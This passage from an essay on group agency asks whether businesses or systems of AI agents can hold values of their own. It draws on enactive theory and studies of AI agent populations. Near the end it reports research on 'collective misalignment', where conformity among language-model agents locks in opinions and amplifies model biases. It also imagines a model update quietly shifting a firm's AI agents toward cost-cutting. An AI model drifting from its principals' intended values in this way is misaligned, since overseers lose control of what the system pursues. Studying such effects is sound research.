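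When the robots interacted, their neurons showed both oscillation and chaos. Stapleton and Froese conclude that the neurons, the robots' bodies and the interaction between them formed one system, and that nobody could explain either neuron's activity by studying that neuron alone.

This seems right, and the mathematics makes it unusually clear. But a neuron that received signals from a swinging pendulum could oscillate too, and nobody would say the two share a point of view. The robots also don't count as agents under the enactive definition. The simulation shows that an interaction can give its participants new behaviour, but not that it creates a new subject.

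### Finding someone by touch

Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014) studied 17 pairs of real people in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*. Each person moved an "avatar" left and right along an invisible line in virtual space, and felt a touch signal whenever it met an object. There were three objects, all the same size: the partner's avatar, a "shadow" that copied the partner's movements at a fixed distance but through which the partner could feel nothing, and an object that did not move. The partner's avatar and the shadow moved identically, so a person could tell them apart only by whether they responded to contact.

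Each pair had 15 one-minute trials. Players could click once per trial, when they thought they were in contact with their partner. A correct click earned the team a point and a wrong one lost a point, but nobody learned the results until the experiment ended.

In an earlier version of the experiment, by Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart, most clicks were also correct. But players were about as likely to click after touching the shadow as after touching the partner. They clicked on the partner more often mainly because they touched the partner more often. When two searching players touched, both moved back and forth over the same spot and so stayed in contact. A player who found the shadow soon lost it, because the partner felt nothing and moved on. The players' interaction therefore led to mostly correct clicks, although neither player could tell the partner from the shadow.

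Froese and his co-authors told players to help each other, and this time players could partly tell the difference. They clicked after 1.17 per cent of contacts with the partner, 0.65 per cent of those with the shadow and 0.20 per cent of those with the static object. Of 386 clicks, 338 were correct, and the median player's accuracy was 92 per cent. Both players clicked correctly in 131 of the 255 trials, and just one player did in 76. When both were right, they often clicked within two seconds of each other, although neither could perceive the other's click.

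After each trial in which they clicked, players rated how clearly they had experienced their partner, from 1 ("no experience") to 4 ("clear experience"). The researchers also measured how well the players took turns at moving and being touched in the ten seconds before a click. A score of 1 meant perfect turn-taking. In *The Feeling Is Mutual*, Froese, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues (2020) later repeated the experiment with 10 pairs and 20 trials per pair.

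| Kind of click | Mean clarity, 2014 | Mean turn-taking, 2014 | Rated "clear experience", 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and partner also correct | 3.11 | 0.23 | 44% |
| Correct, but partner not | 2.75 | 0.14 | 20% |
| Wrong | 2.89 | 0.11 | 16% |

In 2014, players reported a significantly clearer experience when both were right than when only one was (P = 0.001). Players who were right alone did not report a significantly clearer experience than players who were wrong. Clarity therefore seemed to depend on mutual recognition, not just on the partner's presence. However, the difference between joint successes and wrong clicks was not quite significant (P = 0.072), and the test compared individual ratings even though each person gave many. The 2020 analysis allowed for these repeated ratings and also linked clarity to mutual recognition. The study was still small, and some participants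 were friends.

In their 2020 paper, Froese and his colleagues distinguish two interpretations of such results. On the weaker one, the players have two separate experiences, each partly shaped by the interaction. On the stronger one, they share a single experience that each grasps from a different perspective. They suggest that synchronised brain activity might make the stronger version possible, but they did not record any.

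The weaker interpretation seems sufficient. A good spell of turn-taking gives both players strong evidence at the same time that someone is there, so we would expect both to feel sure and click soon afterwards. Two people on a crackling telephone line may both say "that's better" when it clears, without sharing a single experience. A four-point scale also tells us little about what an experience was like. Wagemann, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues note in *Dancing together in virtual space* (2025) that researchers using this method had not yet systematically studied how participants themselves experience the encounter.

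### A shared perspective without a new subject

Stapleton and Froese take the 2014 results as evidence of a shared "second-person" perspective, in which each player is aware of the other as someone who is aware of them. They mean more by this than two people each thinking of a task as "ours", which each could do privately. But both players keep their own points of view, and no third subject appears. Stapleton and Froese doubt that a football team or a nation would be any different.

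They therefore separate collective agency from collective subjectivity, by which they mean a collective agent's own unified and meaningful point of view. An ant colony might have agency without subjectivity. In their view, subjectivity also depends on a specialised subsystem that monitors and regulates what goes on inside the agent. In animals, a nervous system running through the whole body does this, and we feel its activity as emotion, or as things going well or badly. They think social interaction could not easily provide the same stable regulation without physical integration. A collective subject may therefore have to be a single living body, like a human being, who is a collective of cells.

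An organisation does have something that monitors its internal state. The bakery's bookkeeper notices when cash is running low, and the manager then cuts the flour order. Stapleton and Froese could answer that this process is far too slow and loosely integrated to resemble a nervous system, but that doesn't explain why the parts have to be physically joined.

### Schwitzgebel's conscious country

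The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that requiring a single continuous body is a prejudice. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, starts from materialism, the view that we are conscious because of how our matter is organised and not because we have immaterial souls. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If materialism is true, rabbits are conscious, so consciousness doesn't require great intelligence.
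2. Aliens who behaved much as we do would be conscious too, even if their bodies worked very differently.
3. Such aliens could have brains whose parts were scattered, or were themselves animals.
4. So a scattered group made up of animals could be conscious, even if it wasn't very intelligent.
5. The United States has the features that materialists usually think make brains conscious.
6. So the United States is probably conscious.

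Schwitzgebel supports the third step with two invented species. "Supersquids" have brains spread over a thousand detachable limbs, which communicate by light signals while they hunt in different parts of the sea. "Antheads" look like woolly mammoths but have ten million insects in place of neurons. They enjoy Shakespeare, although no single insect knows who he is. Both species talk and philosophise as we do, and he thinks it would be chauvinistic to deny that they are conscious.

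For the fifth step, Schwitzgebel compares quantities of information. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or about 10¹⁴ connections in total. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and an eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. If one three-hundredth of what stimulates those cells counts as information from other people, that also comes to 10¹⁴ connections. This count is generous, because it includes the sight of anything people have made, even a wall the viewer painted last year. He accepts that quantity isn't enough. He adds that the country pursues goals, responds to threats, monitors itself through its census and tells other countries its position on foreign affairs.

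He is not sure what the argument establishes. It may support the conclusion, serve as a challenge to materialists to find a criterion that excludes countries, or show that we should distrust general theories of consciousness.

### What a country might lack

Christian List regards firms and states as literally agents but denies that they are conscious. In a 2018 paper on what it is like to be a group agent, he bases a tentative argument for this on the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. On that theory, consciousness arises wherever a system integrates information, but if one such system contains another, only the level that integrates the most is conscious. List suggests that an organisation as a whole integrates less information than the brains of the people in it. He can therefore keep his functionalist account of a company's beliefs and goals without attributing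 feelings to it.

Schwitzgebel objects to the rule that only the most integrated level is conscious. In his example, an election has so many questions on the ballot that the country integrates more information than any voter's brain. Under Tononi's rule, one extra postal vote could make every voter lose consciousness, although they would all go on talking and acting as before. This is a serious problem for the rule, but List's claim that real organisations are poorly integrated might still be true. Without the rule, List would need some minimum level of integration for consciousness, because Tononi allows even a light-sensitive diode a tiny amount of consciousness, and a country would presumably have some too.

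Other philosophers have suggested different reasons to deny that countries are conscious. Fred Dretske suggested that a conscious being's representations must not depend on other people's intentions, as a thermometer's do. Schwitzgebel answers that citizens are parts of their country, not outsiders who interpret it. David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that a country's abilities come mostly from those of its people and only slightly from relations between them. The same would be true of an anthead run by two tiny people chatting inside its hump, and one might well deny that it was conscious. Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit's visual system may also do most of the processing needed to spot a snake before passing on the result. He adds that the United States has hundreds of millions of people exchanging information, not two.

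Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, proposes a narrower principle, that a group is not conscious if it has conscious members who stand in a certain functional relation to the whole. Schwitzgebel (2016) replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle may not exclude all existing groups, that it makes a group's consciousness depend oddly on details inside its members, and that it looks ad hoc.

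Schwitzgebel makes a good case against requiring one continuous body. His fifth step is weaker, because nobody knows which features of brains produce experience. Rabbits share the features that materialists list, and probably most of the relevant ones that nobody has identified. Supersquids don't share our biology, but they report having a unified stream of experience. The United States isn't built like a brain, and although its officials announce its policies, they don't report what it is like to be the United States. This doesn't prove that the country has no experiences, but it justifies more confidence that rabbits and supersquids have them than that countries do.

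### Needs or experience?

If having values requires experience, organisations probably have no values. But bacteria wouldn't have values either, unless they have experiences, and the enactive account would lose its standard example of something with values. That account requires needs and self-regulation, but not experience.

Someone might reasonably require more for a point of view than needs and a way of meeting them. A candle flame that powered its own draught shield would have both, yet nothing would seem to matter to it. A burnt paw does matter to a dog, and the obvious difference is that the dog feels pain.

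But feeling a desire doesn't show that it comes from within. If a hypnotist gave someone a craving for fresh bread, it might feel just like any other craving. People also don't have to be feeling anything to have values. An honest woman is still honest in dreamless sleep, although she does have experiences when she is awake, and an organisation such as a bakery may never have any. A value seems to be someone's own because of its place among the things that guide and sustain them, and an organisation could have values of its own in this way without feeling anything.

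Froese, Karelin and Ikegami raise a version of the exclusion argument in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory* that threatens any such view. Applied to the bakery, the objection would be that training and records already keep frozen dough out, so saying that the bakery values fresh dough explains nothing further. They propose that behaviour guided by meaning should be measurably less predictable, though they admit that this is speculative. A simpler answer is that valuing fresh dough may just consist in being organised in this way, so the value and the organisation aren't rival explanations. Requiring experience for having values wouldn't remove the difficulty, because the same question arises about what a feeling adds to the brain activity underlying it.

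So a group can be the source of its values without being conscious. Needs are enough for the most basic values, such as staying in business. Commitments the organisation itself maintains could support more specific ones, such as making its dough fresh. Conscious experience seems to matter more for whether anything can be good or bad *for* the group in a way that deserves sympathy. If the bakery switched to frozen dough, it would fail by its own standard, but as far as anyone can tell, only people would be upset by it.

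## Does the case for groups extend to systems made of AI agents?

If a bakery could have values of its own without feeling anything, we can't rule out that a group of AI systems could too just because its members may feel nothing. But the bakery has living people in it, who need their wages and care about at least some of what happens there. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that works towards a goal by planning steps and using other software. Several agents can divide up a job much as employees do. Whether it matters that none of them is alive depends on which theory of agency one accepts.

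### Corporations and AI systems as agents of one kind

List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) treats corporations and AI systems as two kinds of non-human agent. Both can have the beliefs, goals and capacity to act that his definition requires, a corporation through people and rules, and an AI system through software and hardware. Since the definition doesn't specify what an agent must be made of, it can also cover a system made of AI agents. Suppose one program forecasts how much flour a chain of bakeries will need, another compares suppliers, and a third places the orders. If they keep a consistent record of the stock and reliably prevent it from running out, List's definition gives no reason to deny that together they form an agent.

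The discursive dilemma can arise here too. Three programs could cast the same votes as the three judges in the breach-of-contract case, and premise-based voting would commit the group to a conclusion that two of them reject. But this requires the programs to disagree, and three copies of one model with the same information will tend to give the same answers, so the group's judgement will be the model's. A firm staffed by copies might still be an agent on List's account, but it would have little of the independence from its members that List and Pettit found in human groups.

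List gives three conditions for holding an agent responsible for a choice:

- It is a moral agent, meaning that it can judge whether its options are right or wrong and act on those judgements.
- It has the information it needs to assess the options, or can get it.
- It has enough control to choose between them.

The flour programs fail the first condition if they have no way to assess whether to buy from a supplier that mistreats its workers. A corporation can meet all three conditions through its procedures, such as a committee that reviews orders on ethical grounds and can cancel them. List thinks an AI system could in principle meet them too. He suggests that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents or someone has accepted liability.

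List is more cautious about moral status. A corporation's rights can be limited and justified by their usefulness to people. He would consider a stronger status for AI systems only if they became conscious, which he regarded in 2021 as very hypothetical.

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is a status people attribute to one another, and sometimes to machines, in particular social situations. They therefore think it is a mistake to look for agency inside the system. They cite a study by Anicker and Flaßhoff in which some people who talked to a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others did not. On this view, it makes no sense to say that AI models have more and more agency. Companies have a motive to say it anyway, because people may then blame the "agent" instead of the firm that built it.

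The warning about blame is a good one, but it doesn't depend on their theory. A court can fine a company and also prosecute its directors, and the law could treat an AI system and its maker in the same way. The users' disagreement doesn't show much either, because people can disagree about a question that has a right answer, such as whether a coral is alive.

### Second-order emergence

Stapleton and Froese apply the enactive conditions instead, and conclude that in ordinary multi-agent software, neither the individual programs nor the system they form is an agent. In the flour example, programmers decided where each program begins and ends, and what the three are for together. None of the programs acts to satisfy a need of its own, and neither does the whole system. If they order too little flour, the chain loses money, but the programs run just as before until somebody stops them.

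Stapleton and Froese think this can be avoided, but a designer would have to achieve what Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, call second-order emergence. An engineer who wants robots to flock can build the robots and let the flocking arise from their interaction. In second-order emergence, a new agent has to arise and then produce the behaviour the engineer wanted. She can't build that agent directly, but can only design surroundings in which one might form and begin to maintain itself.

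Froese and Ziemke propose two principles for such work:

1. The system must be able to generate its own identity at some level of description.
2. The system must be able to regulate its interaction with its surroundings in relation to a viability constraint, which is a limit it has to stay within.

The first principle comes from a contrast between robots, which stay the same robot whether on or off, and organisms, which are no longer living once all their activity stops. Froese and Ziemke call this principle "the hard problem of enactive AI" because it seems to rule out the two most popular ways of making autonomous robots. The first is direct design, in which an engineer gives the robot its identity. The second is artificial evolution, in which a computer generates many candidate robots and keeps the best. It has the same problem, because somebody must specify what counts as a candidate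 before selection can start.

Following only the second principle is easier, but it leaves the norms outside the system. Froese and Ziemke discuss an imaginary robot, devised by Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, that has to keep moving around a table without falling off. If the experimenter adds a rule that it must also stay on one side of the table, crossing the middle breaks the rule but changes nothing for the robot. Falling off the edge could smash the robot, just as it could smash a vase. But the robot's movement does nothing to produce or repair the robot, so staying on the table is a condition of its survival without being part of how it maintains itself.

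Froese and Ziemke expect a practical benefit from solving the hard problem. A mechanism that keeps a machine's temperature steady doesn't maintain itself, whereas a system that maintains its whole organisation also maintains the mechanisms that do this. Adding a module that watches for problems and adjusts the program, they think, only moves the weakness to the new module. Many teams of AI agents today have a similar design, in which one agent checks the others' work. If the checker breaks, an engineer has to fix it, unless the agents it checks can also repair it.

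Stapleton and Froese say that even if a designer succeeded, the parts would still not be agents, so the result would be a multi-system agent and not what they mean by collective agency. This matters less for whether the whole has values of its own, since most people would also say that a bacterium is an agent and its molecules are not.

### The missing source of norms

Tomczyk relies on a group's living members to meet the normativity condition. That suggests an argument against groups made entirely of AI agents:

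1. A group has norms of its own only if some of its members have needs from which norms arise.
2. AI agents have no such needs.
3. So a group made entirely of AI agents has no norms of its own.

An enactivist should reject the first premise. A bacterium needs sugar although none of its molecules needs anything, so living parts can't be necessary for a whole to have needs. But this reply also makes the case for human groups harder to make, because they too must then get their norms from how they are organised. Having members with needs is not enough, since a queue is made up of people with needs but has none itself. A human group with no norms of its own can still borrow its members', while a group of AI agents would have to borrow from its owners or users.

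A second reply is to make the AI group's continued existence depend on what it does. Suppose the flour programs become a business that sells forecasts and uses the income to rent the servers the programs run on. The programs cut their prices when sales fall and raise them again when sales recover. The loop in which the programs earn the money that keeps them running seems to be operationally closed, and the price cut is roughly what Di Paolo means by adaptivity.

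Froese and Ziemke could object that the loop isn't precarious, because if the money ran out, the programs would remain intact on a disk and somebody could restart them years later. But some bacteria survive freezing and resume their activity when they thaw, so the possibility of a restart doesn't rule out precariousness. The business would also decay while the files stayed intact, as its customers found other suppliers, its contracts lapsed and its data went out of date. A human firm is precarious in much the same way, since its people usually survive its bankruptcy.

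The third reply is that needs might come from behaviour. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, say that engineers have struggled to make artificial agents that are physically self-individuating. They take up Di Paolo's alternative of building robots whose patterns of sensing and moving sustain themselves, as habits do. Such patterns could ground norms without any metabolism. They model these patterns with the free energy principle, a mathematical theory on which organisms act to keep themselves in the states they expect to be in. The theory also fits swinging pendulums, so they distinguish systems that merely fit it from systems that select actions by their expected consequences. In one simulation, a bacterium learned to find food by selecting actions in this way.

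Critics of the principle argue that its mathematics applies only to systems whose interactions with the environment are symmetrical, which would exclude anything that meets the asymmetry condition. They also argue that the principle leaves out an organism's history. Kiverstein and colleagues think it is too soon to give up, but acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has yet built the models that would answer the critics. So the third reply is still mostly a research programme. A version for groups might have AI agents read notes left by earlier agents, act on them and leave similar notes. This routine might sustain itself, but it could preserve a mistake as easily as a good practice.

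Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, would reject all three replies. An organism makes its own parts, and its first goal, which nobody gave it, is to keep doing so. An algorithm gets its instructions, data and computing environment from somebody else. Jaeger concludes that everything an algorithm does is for somebody else, such as its programmer. He predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory.

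Jaeger is right that programs don't manufacture their own parts, but firms don't manufacture their employees either, so requiring self-manufacture would exclude human organisations along with AI. His point about where goals come from has a similar problem, because the bakery's concern for cheap bread came from its founder and may still have become the bakery's own. His argument is therefore most persuasive to someone who already thinks that only organisms are agents.

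### The verdict on language models

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) applied the enactive definition, which Barandiaran co-wrote, to large language models, the technology behind today's AI agents. These models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Barandiaran and Almendros reached the following verdicts.

| Condition | Met? | Main reasons |
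|---|---|---|
| Individuality | no | it does not produce or sustain itself, and depends on people to maintain it |
| Normativity | no | people set its training objective, and it is not at risk if it does badly |
| Interactional asymmetry | partly | it responds to prompts, but its own output also feeds back into it |

Under individuality, they add that it is hard to say what the system is. It could be the text passing through the model, the fixed set of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which stays the same whether or not it is processing anything. Under normativity, they point out that a model can often find errors in its answer when asked to look, but doesn't do so otherwise. They conclude that a language model is an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks, and that the purposes of its operations come from the people who wrote the texts and trained the model.

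Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that other theories of agency lead to different conclusions. Someone who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella is drawing an inference from a representation of the world. A language model can draw the same inference and tell you to take the umbrella. If agency consists in this kind of reasoning, it is hard to deny that the model is an agent. Their verdict therefore follows from the enactive theory, and would not persuade List.

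They also consider the additions that engineers were already using to turn language models into agents: external memory, planning, checks on earlier output, access to other software, and interaction between several models. They compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and leaves himself notes and photographs so that he can still pursue a goal. With such additions, they say, a model can become less passive, because it changes the conditions under which it will act next. This counts towards interactional asymmetry, but they think the other two conditions remain unmet.

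In 2024 they also worried that AI agents were unreliable. An agent that gets 98 per cent of a cake recipe right might still put a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. AI agents have improved much since then, but the enactive conclusion never depended on how well they perform.

### Memory and persistent goals

Suppose an AI agent has managed the bakery's flour for a year. It keeps a file of what it has learned about each supplier, checks the stock every morning without being asked, and has a standing goal of never letting the bakery run out. The system as a whole does have a lasting internal state, then, and it starts things by itself. If it learns that one mill is slow in August and orders early, it has changed the conditions of its later dealings with that mill. It seems to meet the asymmetry condition about as well as a human buyer does.

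López-Díaz and Gershenson, who require an agent to anticipate possible futures, might be more impressed by this agent than Barandiaran and Almendros would be. But planning ahead doesn't show whose goal the plan serves.

*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) compares several kinds of AI and separates the question of whether a system evaluates its own behaviour from the question of whether the standard it uses is its own. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

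| Kind of system | How it evaluates its behaviour | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning from labelled examples | it doesn't | the people who label the examples |
| Classical planning | it checks whether it has reached a stated goal | the designer |
| Feedback control | it keeps comparing its present state with a target | the designer |
| Reinforcement learning | it learns what its actions lead to over time | the designer, by choosing the reward |

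Reinforcement learning therefore comes closer to the enactive idea than the others, but the standard for evaluating the agent still comes from outside it. Some researchers have tried to reduce this dependence, for instance by rewarding a program for getting better at predicting or controlling its surroundings. Rafiee and Sutton think this makes the evaluation more the agent's own, but they say full enactive autonomy "remains unrealized".

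A bacterium didn't choose its standard either, since evolution gave it a sensor for sugar, but it needs sugar to keep going. A reward is only a number, and a program that earns none may run for as long as one that earns a lot. Similarly, the flour agent's goal persists because it is written in a file, and nothing in the agent starts to fail if the bakery runs out of flour. So memory and persistent goals seem to change the verdict on asymmetry, and perhaps to give the system a more definite identity over time, without giving it norms of its own.

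Rafiee and Sutton ask what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, and suggest battery charge, intact hardware or learned competence as possibilities. Learned competence may be the most interesting, because it can be precarious. A network that keeps learning may lose old skills as it acquires new ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If a program detected that a skill it needed for further learning was fading, and practised that skill, it would be maintaining part of what made it the system it was, much as someone keeps up a language by speaking it. Most AI agents built on language models don't do this, because their networks usually stay fixed while they work, and only their notes change.

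### Firms that are partly machines

Organisations already combine people and machines, as Lewis-Martin pointed out. If a checkout assistant's work is part of the loop that sustains a shop, the same work is presumably still part of it when a machine does it. So on his account of individuality, a firm can be partly artificial.

Language models may differ from checkouts, because they can take part in deciding what to do. Barandiaran and Almendros coin the word "midtended" for agency in which a model helps to form a person's intentions, rather than only helping to carry them out. Suppose the bakery's manager asks a model to draft next year's plan. It suggests closing on Mondays, which she had never considered, and she comes to agree. The intention is hers in the sense that she can explain and defend it. But if every manager in the firm works this way, one model may influence all their plans,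 and their opinions will be less independent than they look.

Barandiaran and Almendros also warn that replacing people with language-using machines removes the human capacity to disobey. Di Paolo worried that a society organised like an organism would leave its members too little freedom. If AI agents replace those members, the concern is instead for people outside the organisation. An employee who thinks an order is cruel may refuse it or tell a newspaper. AI agents may also refuse some requests, but which ones depends largely on how their makers trained them. A firm with fewer people could therefore pursue its aims more effectively but be less likely to discover that they are bad.

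### Replacing the staff one at a time

Suppose the owner of the sixty-person bakery replaces one employee a week with an AI agent, adding robot arms where the job needs hands. The bookkeeper goes first, the manager near the end, and a night cleaner last. The rules, records, suppliers and customers stay the same. Does the bakery stop being an agent at some point?

On List's definition, the bakery need not stop being an agent when AI agents replace its staff. If the replacements do their jobs, the bakery still has beliefs and goals and acts on them. But it may stop being a *responsible* agent if the people who used to ask whether an order was right leave and the AI agents that replace them can't ask this.

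Individuality, the first enactive condition, depends more on money than on people. Each time an AI agent replaces a worker, the bakery pays a computing bill instead of a wage. The loop stays closed as long as the agents' work brings in sales and the sales pay the bills. If the owner pays for the computing herself, however little bread the bakery sells, the loop has the same gap as in the bakery with a rich parent company. She could start doing this in the first week or never.

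Interactional asymmetry also holds when the bakery is made up of AI agents, provided that they respond to what they observe. If they all wait for the owner's instructions, the bakery has become her tool, but the same might be true of a bakery staffed by people too timid to act on their own.

Normativity is the difficult condition. If a group gets its norms from its living members, the bakery loses its norms when its last member, the cleaner, leaves. This seems wrong, because he never saw the accounts or took part in a decision, and the bakery responds to a fall in sales in exactly the same way the week after he goes. The manager may be a more plausible source of the norms, since she noticed when sales fell and did something about it. But if her replacement notices too, and follows the procedures and precedents she left, it is unclear what the bakery has lost.

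The bakery has lost a manager who cared whether it survived. If the norm depended on her caring, it was her norm and not the bakery's. If the bakery's organisation maintained the norm, it can survive her departure. Either way, the bakery has not lost a norm of its own merely because the manager was alive and her replacement isn't. Tomczyk could answer that a norm belongs to the group but needs living people to carry it out, as a person's honesty needs living cells. But Tomczyk would then have to say what the manager did for the norm that her replacement can't do, and pointing out that the manager had needs of her own doesn't seem to answer that.

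The bakery may fail a different condition well before the last person leaves, Tomczyk's requirement that nobody outside an autonomous system impose its rules. Suppose most of the bakery's agents run on another company's model. The company updates the model one night, and the next morning those agents are all readier to cut costs, so the bakery starts buying frozen dough. No outsider could have changed the attitudes of sixty employees overnight. The bakery has become heteronomous, rather like the franchise that follows a manual from head office, except that nobody at the bakery may have seen the new rules. The condition fails once the supplier can change enough of the decisions that matter, which may take replacing forty people or only the manager.

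It is also avoidable, since the bakery could keep its own copy of the model or use models from several companies. Its records and checks might also be strong enough to correct the new version. If an agent proposed frozen dough, the others would object, and a file would explain why the bakery doesn't use it. An update would therefore be a good test of whose rule it is, much like a merger that brings in new employees. If the rule survives a change of model that nobody made with the bakery in mind, the bakery's organisation is probably maintaining it.

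An organisation of AI agents might even create a value. In the earlier example, three successive managers each followed the last one's precedent, until the bakery put low prices before quality although nobody had decided that it should. The managers had to understand the records and extend them to new cases, but they did not have to be alive to do so. If they had been AI agents, people would still have supplied the original concerns for price and quality, through the founder's instructions and the texts that trained the models, but not the ranking of one above the other.

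## Have populations of AI agents formed norms of their own?

Researchers have had groups of language models interact and observed what habits they form. Most of these experiments use very simple games, which make it easier to see where a shared habit comes from.

### Agreeing on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play a naming game, a standard model of how people settle on a word for something. The program repeatedly picks two agents at random from a population of 24, and each chooses one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees a record of its last five turns and is instructed to maximise its own points, but its prompt doesn't mention that it belongs to a population.

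With each of the four models tested, the population ended up using a single letter. This also happened in populations of 200 agents and when agents could choose from the whole alphabet.

Some letters won much more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. In a version with only Q and M, agents with no history chose each letter about half the time. Yet M won all 40 runs with each of two Llama 3 models, 36 of 40 with Llama 2, and 26 of 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (The Claude result is weak evidence by itself, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would be at least that lopsided about 8 per cent of the time.)

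The researchers traced the bias in one of the Llama models to how agents respond to failure. An agent that had played M and met a Q, then played Q and met an M, chose M on its third turn 84.8 per cent of the time. When M and Q were swapped in that history, it chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. This difference makes M slightly more common, so agents succeed with it more often and then stick to it. The bias is absent from a single agent's first choice, but anyone could find it by giving a single agent the right history. This looks like weak emergence, because the outcome is hard to foresee but each step is an agent's response to its own record.

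After a population had settled on one letter, the researchers also added agents that always used the other. The table shows how many of these agents it took to change the convention.

| Model | Population | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

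The zero means the population abandoned Q without outside pressure. Earlier experiments with people had suggested a threshold of about 25 per cent. A follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), found that group size also matters, and that interaction can amplify a model's bias, override it or introduce a new one.

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) objects that the models may be reproducing known results about such games from their training data. It also argues that agreement is almost automatic if agents keep whichever word last matched. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the naming game's designers, answers that the worry about training data may affect some experiments but doesn't rule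 out studying emergent behaviour in these populations. Training could explain why the agents converge at all, but it is harder to see how training on descriptions of naming games would make M beat Q. The bias also appeared when the researchers replaced the letters with random strings. The prompt contained no rule about keeping a matching word, though one model did so 99.4 per cent of the time after a first success.

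These populations have conventions that nobody chose for them, but they don't seem to be agents. The program determines who belongs to the population, and the population has no surroundings to act on. It also has nothing at stake in its convention, since the agents go on matching and collecting points as before if a minority replaces M with Q. The agents resist the change because each is prompted to score points, and matching the majority is how to do that.

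### What the whole predicts

A population might be more unified if its members had to do different things. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents play a game with a hidden target number. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the group succeeds when the proposals add up to the target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know the group's size. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so it helps if some agents adjust more than others.

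To find out whether such a group is more than a collection of guessers, Riedl used a method called information decomposition, which divides the information that several sources give about something into three kinds. Information is redundant if more than one source provides it, as with two thermometers in the same room. It is unique if only one source provides it, and synergistic if it is available only from the sources together. For example, if a staircase light has a switch at each end, you can work out whether the light is on from the positions of both switches, but not from one alone.

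One of Riedl's tests compares how well the group's present state predicts its next state with how well the individual agents predict it:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here V is the group's error, the total minus the target, and Xₖ is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If S is positive, the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the agents' guesses do when the information from each is added up. The test can miss synergy, because it subtracts redundant information once for every agent that has it.

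Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona, with an occupation, personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

| Prompt | Synergy in the group | Do three agents' guesses jointly predict the group's next error? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | yes | no |
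| Personas | yes | no |
| Personas and "think about others" | yes | yes |

Agents also took on more distinct and stable roles when they were given personas, and even more so with the third prompt. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a mere collection of agents into an integrated group.

The evidence for this is more mixed than the table suggests. Only about 3.5 per cent of groups individually passed the test for S at the 5 per cent level, no more than expected by chance, so the finding depends on pooling the groups. The third prompt also didn't significantly change how often groups succeeded. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with both did better (P = 0.014). Four other models gave broadly similar results, except that the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to coordinate.

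Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcome that matters. This is a useful minimum, and it makes disputes about emergence testable. But the staircase light also meets this minimum, and Riedl warns against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated thought. The measure also can't show whose aim the group is pursuing. In this game, the researcher chose the target, and the trial ended when the agents hit it. Like the human chain on the beach, the group had no reason to continue once it had succeeded.

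### Opinions that outlast their cause

A group would be a better candidate for having an attitude of its own if the attitude outlasted its original cause. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) produced this effect in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, using nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent sees what all the others think and chooses which opinion to support. The agents don't remember earlier steps.

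If m is the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, the chance that an agent chooses the first is close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1].

The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures the model's own leaning. When β is large and h is small, a group can get stuck on an opinion its members would otherwise reject. For example, groups of 50 Gemma 3 agents that started evenly divided always came to favour classifying people by gender self-identification over biological sex. When 45 of the 50 started out favouring biological sex, nearly every group kept that view. De Marzo and colleagues call this "collective misalignment", meaning that the group settles on a different opinion than it would have from an even split, whether or not that opinion is harmful.

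They then added 35 agents that always defended the less favoured opinion. The original 50 adopted that opinion and kept it after the 35 were withdrawn. No agent remembered the added ones, so their influence persisted only in the current distribution of opinions. But on renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

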